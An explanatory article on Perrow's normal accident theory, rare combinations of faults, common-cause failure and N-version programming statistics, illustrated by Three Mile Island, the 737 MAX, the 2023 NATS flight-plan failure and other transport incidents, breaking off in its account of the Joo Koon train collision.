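# Safety margins and rare-combination failures in tightly coupled automated systems

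## What is a tightly coupled system, and why does it fail in unexpected ways?

In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, with little time, slack or substitution to stop it. Nuclear plants, power grids, electronic markets and cloud-computing services are common examples. Such systems sometimes fail because several uncommon conditions, each harmless alone, occur together, and these failures baffle the people who run them. The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Engineers and organisational researchers have argued about his explanation ever since.

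### The accident at Three Mile Island

In a plant of this type, the reactor core heats water in a sealed primary circuit. That water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. Feedwater is therefore needed both to generate power and to carry heat away from the reactor. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water and steam, keeps the primary circuit under enough pressure that the water in the core does not boil.

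At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied feedwater to the plant's second reactor stopped. The probable cause was water leaking into the air lines that controlled some valves on a purification unit, which had happened at the plant at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The primary water grew hotter and expanded, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. These responses followed the design. But radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as fission had, and that heat had to be removed.

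Three emergency feedwater pumps started automatically but delivered no water, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test. Investigators never established why they were closed that morning; perhaps nobody had reopened them, or someone had shut them again by mistake. Two lights on the control panel showed the valves' positions, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. After eight minutes, an operator found the closed valves and opened them. The delay had little effect on the reactor, but it distracted the crew from a worse problem.

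That problem was the relief valve, which should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen far enough. It stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes. A panel light that tracked only the valve's power supply correctly showed that the power used to open the valve was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

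No instrument measured the water level around the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that one had seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal running. The operators judged the amount of water by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two large injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since a circuit without a cushion of steam is hard to control, so they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This would have been sensible if the relief valve had been closed, as they believed, but it was open, and the core was left with too little water. Steam bubbles then formed in the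 reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, which raised the level further and seemed to confirm that the circuit had plenty of water.

The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, which was another clue. But a small leak had kept that pipe hot for some time before the accident, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. By the time someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., the top of the core was out of the water. Part of the fuel melted. The releases of radioactivity were small. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

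This sequence illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The closed emergency valves were a latent fault, a defect or failure that is present but has no visible effect until other conditions occur. The loss of the main pumps was the triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a latent fault or a known limitation into harmful behaviour. The emergency pumps provided redundancy, which means having extra components that can do the job if the first ones fail. Two valves, probably closed for the same reason, made all three pumps useless at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason.

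A safety margin is the distance between where a system is expected to operate and where it fails. One margin in this kind of reactor is the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point, which high pressure keeps wide. The stuck valve let the pressure drop, and after five and a half minutes the gap was gone. The tight coupling showed when the steam generators, without feedwater, boiled dry in under two minutes, long before anyone had worked out what was wrong. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in many ways their designers did not foresee. In this case, a leak made the water level appear to rise, and the crew said afterwards that they had never met such a combination of events, either in the plant or in a simulator.

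### Perrow's scheme

Perrow began studying the subject while advising the presidential inquiry into the accident. He sorted technologies along two dimensions. Interactions between parts may be linear, following an expected and visible sequence, or complex, and coupling may be loose or tight. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give an example of each combination.

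| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: the steps follow a known order, and work can usually wait | Universities: many people and units affect each other, but a colleague can take over a class |
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport: a blocked line soon holds up the trains behind it, in an order staff can foresee | Nuclear plants: parts affect each other by unforeseen paths, within seconds |

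Perrow worried about the systems in the bottom right-hand cell. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), he argues that a major accident in such a system becomes almost inevitable over time, whatever its owners do to make it safer. He calls these accidents "normal" because they arise from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Good management can therefore postpone them but cannot rule them out.

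Good management can't rule out these accidents, partly because tight coupling and complexity require conflicting kinds of authority. Small mishaps escalate fast in a tightly coupled system, so it needs central control and drilled responses. But when the system is also complex, only the people close to the equipment can work out what is happening, and they need discretion to act. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, identifies this conflict as the reason the theory treats accidents as unavoidable. At Three Mile Island, the operators applied a drilled response to a situation it did not fit.

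Safety equipment can also cause unexpected failures. A backup device adds its own ways of failing and its own connections to the rest of the system, and people who trust it may take more risks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells one of Perrow's cases, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an additional safety feature broke loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

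### Two lines of reply

Organisational researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick answered that some organisations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called these high-reliability organisations. They attributed the good record to leaders who put safety alongside performance and get everyone to agree on it, a shared culture of reliability, constant learning from near misses, and heavy use of redundancy. They also argued that authority in these organisations shifts between central and local control depending on the situation, and that experienced front-line staff may depart from a procedure when they see good reason to.

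The high-reliability cases are a weaker rebuttal of Perrow than they look. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers removed the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves wrote that these organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems and had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories. On this reading, the high-reliability cases belong in the safer cells of Perrow's table, and he would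 have predicted their good record.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools on a harder case, the command and control of American nuclear weapons, and reached conclusions closer to Perrow's. A 1979 incident shows why. According to Ding, training data entered the missile-warning computers at the same time as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that was not happening.

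Nancy Leveson, an engineer who co-wrote the 2011 paper, disagrees with both camps. She argues that the high-reliability school confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause harm. A system can cause harm even when every part meets its specification, because of how the parts interact. At Three Mile Island, for example, a more reliable valve light would have misled the operators just as much. Employees who reliably pursue a production target may likewise be making the system less safe.

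Leveson objects that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow takes seriously. Designers can also remove a hazard altogether, use a less dangerous material, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks that make a dangerous sequence impossible, and many of these measures make a system simpler. They can also protect people without foreseeing every cause of an accident, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships. This seems right, and it makes Perrow's conclusion much less fatalistic, but it doesn't dispute his diagnosis. Leveson and her co-authors concede that designers choose tight coupling and complexity because these bring efficiency and extra functions. They say that simpler designs can usually reach the same basic goals, but an operator under commercial pressure may also want the efficiency and extra functions.

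### Has anyone tested the theory?

High-reliability researchers classed air traffic control as tightly coupled, their critics class it as loosely coupled, and there is no agreed measure to settle the question. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, cites earlier complaints that the theory's concepts are ill defined and that it has no criteria for measuring interactive complexity or coupling. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can always reclassify a system that does not fit. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record cannot refute it either, because years without a normal accident never rule out a later one.

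*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found very few tests of Perrow's theory since his book appeared. The main attempt to test it quantitatively is Frederick Wolf's work on oil refineries. As Sammarco describes it, Wolf modelled each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where pipes join or where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity representing the largest number of different states the plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. In a related analysis of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reported a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between a plant's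 reliability and the resources available to it, which Wolf treated as an organisational side of coupling.

This evidence supports a modest version of the claim. The index applies only to refineries, and complexity may correlate with accidents simply because a plant with more pipes and joints has more places to leak, even if no two faults ever combine. A higher accident rate in complex plants also doesn't show that accidents are inevitable.

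Sammarco, who worked at a US mining-safety laboratory, had 32 people operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system, half starting with each. He then asked how predictable, observable and usable they had found each version, and they rated the more complex one lower on all three. The experiment measured people's impressions of a lighting system rather than accidents, but it bears on Perrow's claim that complex designs can leave operators unable to tell what the machine is doing.

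### Software, AI and faults that people already knew about

Perrow named software as an area that his theory had neglected, and Bianchi and colleagues extend it to artificial intelligence. In 2022 they classed AI systems as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another, and they expected the coupling to tighten. They also saw checkpoints disappearing. Older translation programs worked in separate stages, each with its own sanity checks, whereas a single neural network goes from input to output with nowhere to catch an error in between. They add two dimensions to Perrow's two. The first is availability, since anyone can obtain and connect these models, and the second is incompleteness, since a model works only up to some level of accuracy. One of their remedies is to loosen the coupling. For example, a car that takes spoken instructions could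 ask the driver to confirm before it acts. They conclude that a normal accident in AI is only a matter of time. Some of the failures they list did grave harm. An automated system in India denied food rations to an applicant, who then starved, and a program that mistranslated "Good morning" as "Attack them" led to an innocent man's arrest. The incidents they tie directly to Perrow's framework are less serious, and one of them, in which a voice assistant played pornography to a child who had asked for a song, was a foreseeable error passed from one component to the next.

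Other critics doubt that the famous disasters were unforeseeable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people inside the organisations usually knew of the hazards but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Three Mile Island gives their argument some support. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared eight investigations of the accident. Its report, *Three Mile Island*, records that the regulator had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important.

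In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident and that a better safety culture in the Army would not have prevented it, because the failure lay in the gap between the soldiers and the contractor who wrote the code. He traces three other accidents to the same gap: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, Patriot strikes on friendly aircraft in 2003, and the collision of the USS *John McCain* in 2017. He describes how such accidents can result from known faults that nobody fixed, confusing controls, or weaknesses that nobody found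 because developers hardly spoke to users.

Ding and Perrow disagree more about remedies than about what happened. If a fault is known, someone can fix it, and Ding's proposal that soldiers test software early and often is more useful than resignation. But people can know about each fault without expecting the combination. At Three Mile Island, the air lines had leaked and the drain pipe had run hot before, and neither problem had done much harm. At Dhahran, the specialists knew exactly what the timing error would do on a computer left running for long periods, but they did not hurry the correction because they did not think anyone would leave one running that long.

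## Why do rare combinations of faults occur more often than predicted?

Engineers usually estimate the chance of a combination of faults by multiplying the chances of the individual faults. If a pump and a valve are each out of order 1 per cent of the time, the estimate for both together is one in 10,000. A third fault with the same probability lowers the estimate to one in a million, which most people consider too unlikely to worry about.

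Multiplying the probabilities of individual faults gives the correct probability of their combination if the faults are independent, meaning that learning of one would not change the estimated probability of the others. Even then, people can underestimate how often rare combinations occur if they consider only one of the many possible combinations, or forget that a hidden fault can last long enough to overlap with others. Often the faults are not independent, because they share a cause or because the same stress brings them out.

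### Many possible combinations

Suppose a plant has 100 conditions that could contribute to an accident, such as a closed valve, a mislabelled gauge or a new employee on shift. Each is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. A specific set of three will coincide one time in a million. But there are 161,700 possible sets of three, so at least three of the 100 conditions are present together about 8 per cent of the time.

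Most of those days pass without harm, because most sets are harmless. A mislabelled gauge does not matter if nobody needs to read it. But if only one set in 1,000 is dangerous, there are still about 162 dangerous sets, and the chance that at least one of them is present is about 160 in a million. If the conditions change from day to day, a dangerous set occurs about once in 17 years at one plant and about six times a year across a company with 100 such plants. In practice, nobody knows what fraction of the sets is dangerous. Perrow's idea of interactive complexity is, in effect, that the fraction is larger than designers think and that they cannot list the dangerous sets.

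The owner of a reactor needs to know the chance that any set of conditions will uncover the core. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions that coincided at Three Mile Island covers only one such set. After an accident, it is easy to make the same mistake and conclude from that calculation that the accident was a freak, even though other sets of conditions could also have uncovered the core.

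### Faults that stay hidden

If a backup pump breaks while idle, the fault can go unnoticed until someone tests or needs the pump. Suppose the backup breaks on average once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the main pump fails, the chance that the backup broke in that same hour is one in 100,000, but the chance that it was already broken is far higher and depends on how often staff test it.

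With an inspection every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the chance that a fault arises between two inspections is about 1 per cent. The fault may arise early or late in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it, and the pump is out of action about 0.5 per cent of the time. The general rule, which holds as long as faults are rare within one interval, is:

average unavailability ≈ failure rate × inspection interval ÷ 2

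If staff inspect the same pump every 10,000 hours instead (about every 14 months), it is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. If the main pump fails once a year, the plant loses both pumps about once in 200 years on the first schedule and once in 20 years on the second.

The inspection interval matters even more when there are two backups. If each is out of action 5 per cent of the time, multiplying the two figures gives 0.25 per cent for both at once. But if staff inspect both on the same day, the chance of being broken peaks for both just before the next inspection, and the true figure is about 0.33 per cent. Inspecting them alternately, half an interval apart, lowers it to about 0.21 per cent.

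Inspections can introduce faults, which the rule ignores, so more inspection isn't always better. For example, staff may close a valve for a test and forget to reopen it, as may have happened at Three Mile Island.

### Shared causes

Redundant equipment often shares a design, a maintenance crew, a power supply or a room, and a problem with any of these can disable all of it at once. Engineers usually quantify this with the beta-factor model. The model treats redundant equipment as channels, which are sets of equipment that do the same job in parallel. Beta is the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channels.

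If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5 per cent of the failures are shared, both fail together about 5 times in 100,000 demands (5 per cent of 1 in 1,000), or 50 times as often. Independent coincidences add less than one in a million to this. Adding a third channel of the same kind would reduce the failure rate to one in a billion under independence, but under the beta-factor model the rate stays at about 5 in 100,000 because the shared cause disables all three channels. Making each channel ten times more reliable improves the pair only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if failures were independent.

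A beta of 5 per cent is low. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 guide with some data for values between 7 and 40 per cent. In the guide's example, a system needs two of its three channels to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the channels failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic allowance for shared causes, that limit falls to 5.

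Littlewood also doubts that beta stays constant. Making each channel more reliable might remove mainly the faults peculiar to one channel and leave the shared ones. Beta would then rise as the channels improve, and the system as a whole would gain little. He found hardly any hard evidence on the question, so an analyst who applies a beta from older equipment to better equipment may be too optimistic.

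The nuclear industry has worked on common-cause failure longest. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first modelling guidance to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. When NRC analysts judge how serious a lapse at a plant was, they raise both the failure probability of the affected component and the probability of common-cause failure, since the same lapse may have affected every redundant component. In the NRC's experience, the second adjustment often accounts for much of the risk.

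### Stress

Faults can also coincide because the same conditions make each of them more likely, even if no single cause disables everything. Suppose that two faults occur only when the system is under stress, such as in extreme weather, and that it is under stress 10 per cent of the time. During those periods, each fault has a 10 per cent chance of being present, independently of the other. Each is therefore present 1 per cent of the time overall, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the pair. The true figure is 10 per cent of 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or one in 1,000, ten times the estimate. For three such faults, the true figure is 100 times the estimate.

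Littlewood describes a general version that Hughes published in 1987. An emergency cooling system has two similar pumps and needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of this type, so the second is more likely than usual to fail as well. Write p for a pump's chance of failing in a given environment, which is higher in some environments than in others. Then, averaged over environments:

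chance that both fail = (average p)² + variance of p

The first term is the result of ordinary multiplication. The second is the variance of p, which is never negative. In the weather example the terms are 0.0001 and 0.0009, which sum to one in 1,000. The variance is zero only if every environment is equally harsh. At the opposite extreme, each environment disables either every pump or none, so the second pump adds no protection.

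Routine statistics can easily miss this dependence. In the weather example, the chance of the second fault rises from 1 to 10 per cent when the first is present, but the correlation between the two is only about 0.09, which most analysts would call weak. Analysts also have no faults to observe during the 90 per cent of the time when the weather is calm.

Statisticians use the term tail dependence for a link that persists among the most extreme values. Consider two ropes that moor a ship. When the first is under a strain that it reaches only 1 per cent of the time, how often is the second under an equally rare strain? An analyst can repeat the question for strains that each rope reaches 0.1 per cent of the time, then 0.01 per cent, and so on. If the strains were independent, the answers would be 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, shrinking towards zero. If the worst strains on both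 ropes come from the same storms, the answers may instead level off above zero, and the ropes are then tail-dependent. The standard bell-curve model for two correlated quantities has no tail dependence unless the correlation is perfect. Someone who fits that model to measurements from ordinary weather can therefore get the everyday link right and still badly underestimate how often both ropes reach breaking strain together. (If one rope does snap, the other must also take its load, which is how cascades begin.)

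### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program fail on the same inputs, so a spare copy gives no protection against a programming error. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write a program separately from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability was calculated by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, which assumes that programs written independently also fail independently.

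*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same errors from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about 20 years of real use, and compared the results with those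 of a separate, heavily tested program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. The excess was proportionally larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where independence implies fewer than one, and eight failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level by a wide margin.

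Some of the shared errors came from plausible misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other people's.

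Many programs failed together without sharing a fault. Knight and Leveson later wrote that some of the faults behind these joint failures seemed unrelated and lay in different parts of the programs. The programmers had made different mistakes in handling the same kinds of input.

### Why hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. They imagined all the programmers who might write a given program, and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work without contact, their programs fail independently on any one input, each with a probability equal to that input's difficulty. But nobody knows how difficult the next input will be. If one program fails on it, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program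 is more likely to fail too.

The reasoning for the two pumps also applies here, with inputs in place of environments. The chance that both programs fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

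The gap is small for the coins because 40 and 60 per cent are close. For software it can be huge, since most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99 per cent of the time and never causes a failure, while the other four have difficulties of 10 to 70 per cent. A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands. Multiplying that rate by itself gives 0.0034 per cent as the predicted rate at which two programs fail together. The true figure is 0.37 per cent, more than 100 times as high, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

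Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how often a majority vote fails when there are more versions. They had no data on how difficult inputs are, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, in which at most 10 per cent of programmers get any given input wrong. Five versions then fail about 100 times less often than one, whereas they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. If more than half of programmers get certain inputs wrong, adding versions makes the vote on those inputs worse, because a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority.

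High quality doesn't make failures independent either. Independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread over the inputs, and when a program fails only on a few very hard inputs, its failures are spread very unevenly.

### The dispute over diverse software

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA criticized the 1986 experiment. They called its programming process "casual", objected that the problem was small and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

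Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not reported how often its programs failed together, so it had not tested independence. Its 64-page specification laid down the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the earlier group may have picked difficult inputs on purpose. Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. That group wrote 20 versions by a method close to UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

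Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question, but their data also show a real benefit from diverse software. Many readers, especially in the United States, wrongly took the result as a reason not to use it at all. On a million inputs, the average single version failed about 700 times and the average three-version system about 40 times, a reduction of more than 90%. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version system would have failed only about once. *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version* (Hatton, 1997) reanalysed the same data and concluded that several average versions may well beat one good one, and that their advantage probably grows as the individual versions improve.

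These are averages, but a safety engineer has to vouch for one particular system. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-version systems in the experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The engineer can't use the theory to determine whether a given system is one of the less reliable ones, because measuring the difficulty of each input would require many independently written programs.

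This matters because multiplying failure probabilities had offered a way to avoid testing. To be 99 per cent confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, and for once in 10,000 they need about 46,000. Testing two programs to one in 1,000 each and claiming one in a million for the pair would take far fewer tests than testing the pair to that level. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that without independence, someone has to measure the pair's reliability directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. For airliners, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

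The other objection was cost, since writing three versions cost roughly three times as much as writing one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with the method again. However, versions written by AI models that share the same errors would lose much of the benefit.

Designers can also try to make the versions differ by requiring different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods, so that the inputs that are hard for one team are easy for another. In a 1989 extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model, Littlewood and Miller showed that two such versions could in principle fail together even less often than independence implies. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop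 software would do little to prevent the faults that make programs fail together. It is more promising to measure altitude with two instruments that work on different physical principles, because the two programs then receive different inputs and solve different problems.

Aircraft makers have made different choices about diverse software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. Airbus used it in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families, although its safety certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the conversations between software engineers and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Such errors can affect every version, however independently the teams work. Both companies used different types of processor to guard against hardware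 design faults.

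## How have aircraft, air traffic control and railways failed when conditions coincided?

Five transport failures between 2017 and 2026 each began with something small: a flight plan, a sensor, possibly a particle of radiation, a trackside circuit and a router. They differ in how much else had to go wrong. In several, the backup failed for a reason connected with the original fault.

### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

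NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, uses an automatic system to prepare flight plans for its controllers. Airlines send their plans to Eurocontrol, a European coordinating agency, which sends NATS the plans for flights that cross British airspace. The system then works out where each flight will enter and leave that airspace. In 2023 the system had a backup that ran the same software.

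At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August, a public holiday, the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the entry point to British airspace, but the exit point was not named in the airline's filed route, so it searched for the next waypoint. This was Deauville in France, coded DVL, but the system mistakenly selected Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code and lay earlier on the route. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software could not resolve this and stopped, as designed, to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also stopped, all within about 20 seconds.

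Controllers still had radar and radio, and their computers already held about four hours of flight data, but the repair took longer than this remaining margin. An on-call engineer tried to fix the system from home, then took about 90 minutes to reach the site. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. Staff entered flight plans by hand, which was far too slow for a holiday weekend, so NATS restricted traffic. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

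NATS reported that the system had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without meeting this problem. The plan that caused the failure combined three features that are harmless on their own: two of its waypoints shared a code, those waypoints lay on opposite sides of British airspace, and the filed route did not name the exit point. The system took about five years to handle 15 million plans, so a one-in-15-million input should be expected about once every five years.

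Stopping was a reasonable response to a flight plan that made no sense, but the system could have set that plan aside and kept processing the others. NATS first added a filter to catch similar plans, and the manufacturer then corrected the software. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority made 34 recommendations in 2024, including better contingency planning at NATS and better treatment of stranded passengers.

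### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the pilots brought the nose back up with the trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

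In October 2018 engineers at the Indonesian airline Lion Air replaced one of these sensors on a MAX. An earlier repair had left the replacement reading about 21 degrees too high, and Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the engineers had tested it properly after fitting it. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that drives the stabilizer and landed safely, but their written report did not mention switching off the motor. On the flight after that, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

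An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 and killed 157 people. One of its sensors failed shortly after take-off. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. This crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

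Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup but left MCAS out of their manual. It assumed that they would recognise an unwanted movement and start to counter it within about three seconds, and that repeated activations would be no worse than one. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the stabilizer in a simulator, without the false sensor signal that would cause the movement in service. That signal also shakes the captain's control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. A sensor fault and a slow response were therefore not independent, because the fault both created the danger and made it harder for the crew to understand.

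Boeing also classed the failure as less than catastrophic in normal flight, so certification rules did not require a design that could survive any single sensor fault. Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software and simulator training. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

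### The Airbus A320 and radiation

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little altitude, but the crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on.

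A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Airbus found that one software version on the ELAC, a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, was vulnerable to this kind of error. The A320 has two of these computers, and one can take over if the other fails. But a computer can keep running on corrupted data, and the other won't take over until a check catches the error.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency warned that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. It ordered airlines to fix the computer before the affected aircraft carried passengers again. Most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft needed only the previous software version, which took a few hours to install, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

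Airbus blamed radiation, and airlines acted on that explanation when the NTSB had not yet reached a conclusion. The European agency called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said solar radiation had not been especially strong that day and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead.

In October 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people. One of its three air-data units had been sending brief false spikes in its readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight computers could filter out a single spike, but not two that arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Australian investigators knew of only three times that this type of unit had failed in this way, in more than 128 million hours of operation. They considered whether radiation had triggered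 the failure but found too little evidence to decide.

Airlines were right to restore the old software without waiting for the NTSB. The change was cheap, and it removed a weakness whether or not a particle had caused this dive.

### The Joo Koon train collision

In 2017 Singapore was replacing the signalling on its East-West metro line while trains kept running. A new extension used the new system and the rest of the line used the old one, so trains running on both sections had to work with both systems. The new system kept other trains out of a protective zone around each train, which engineers called a bubble.

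On the morning of 15 November a train passed over a faulty trackside circuit, and the software removed the train's protective distance. The train later stopped at Joo Koon station, and the one behind it halted about 36 metres away. The second train then moved off automatically and hit the first at about 16 kilometres an hour, injuring 38 people. According to the Land Transport Authority, the operator SMRT and the signalling supplier Thales, nobody had foreseen that a faulty circuit could have this effect.

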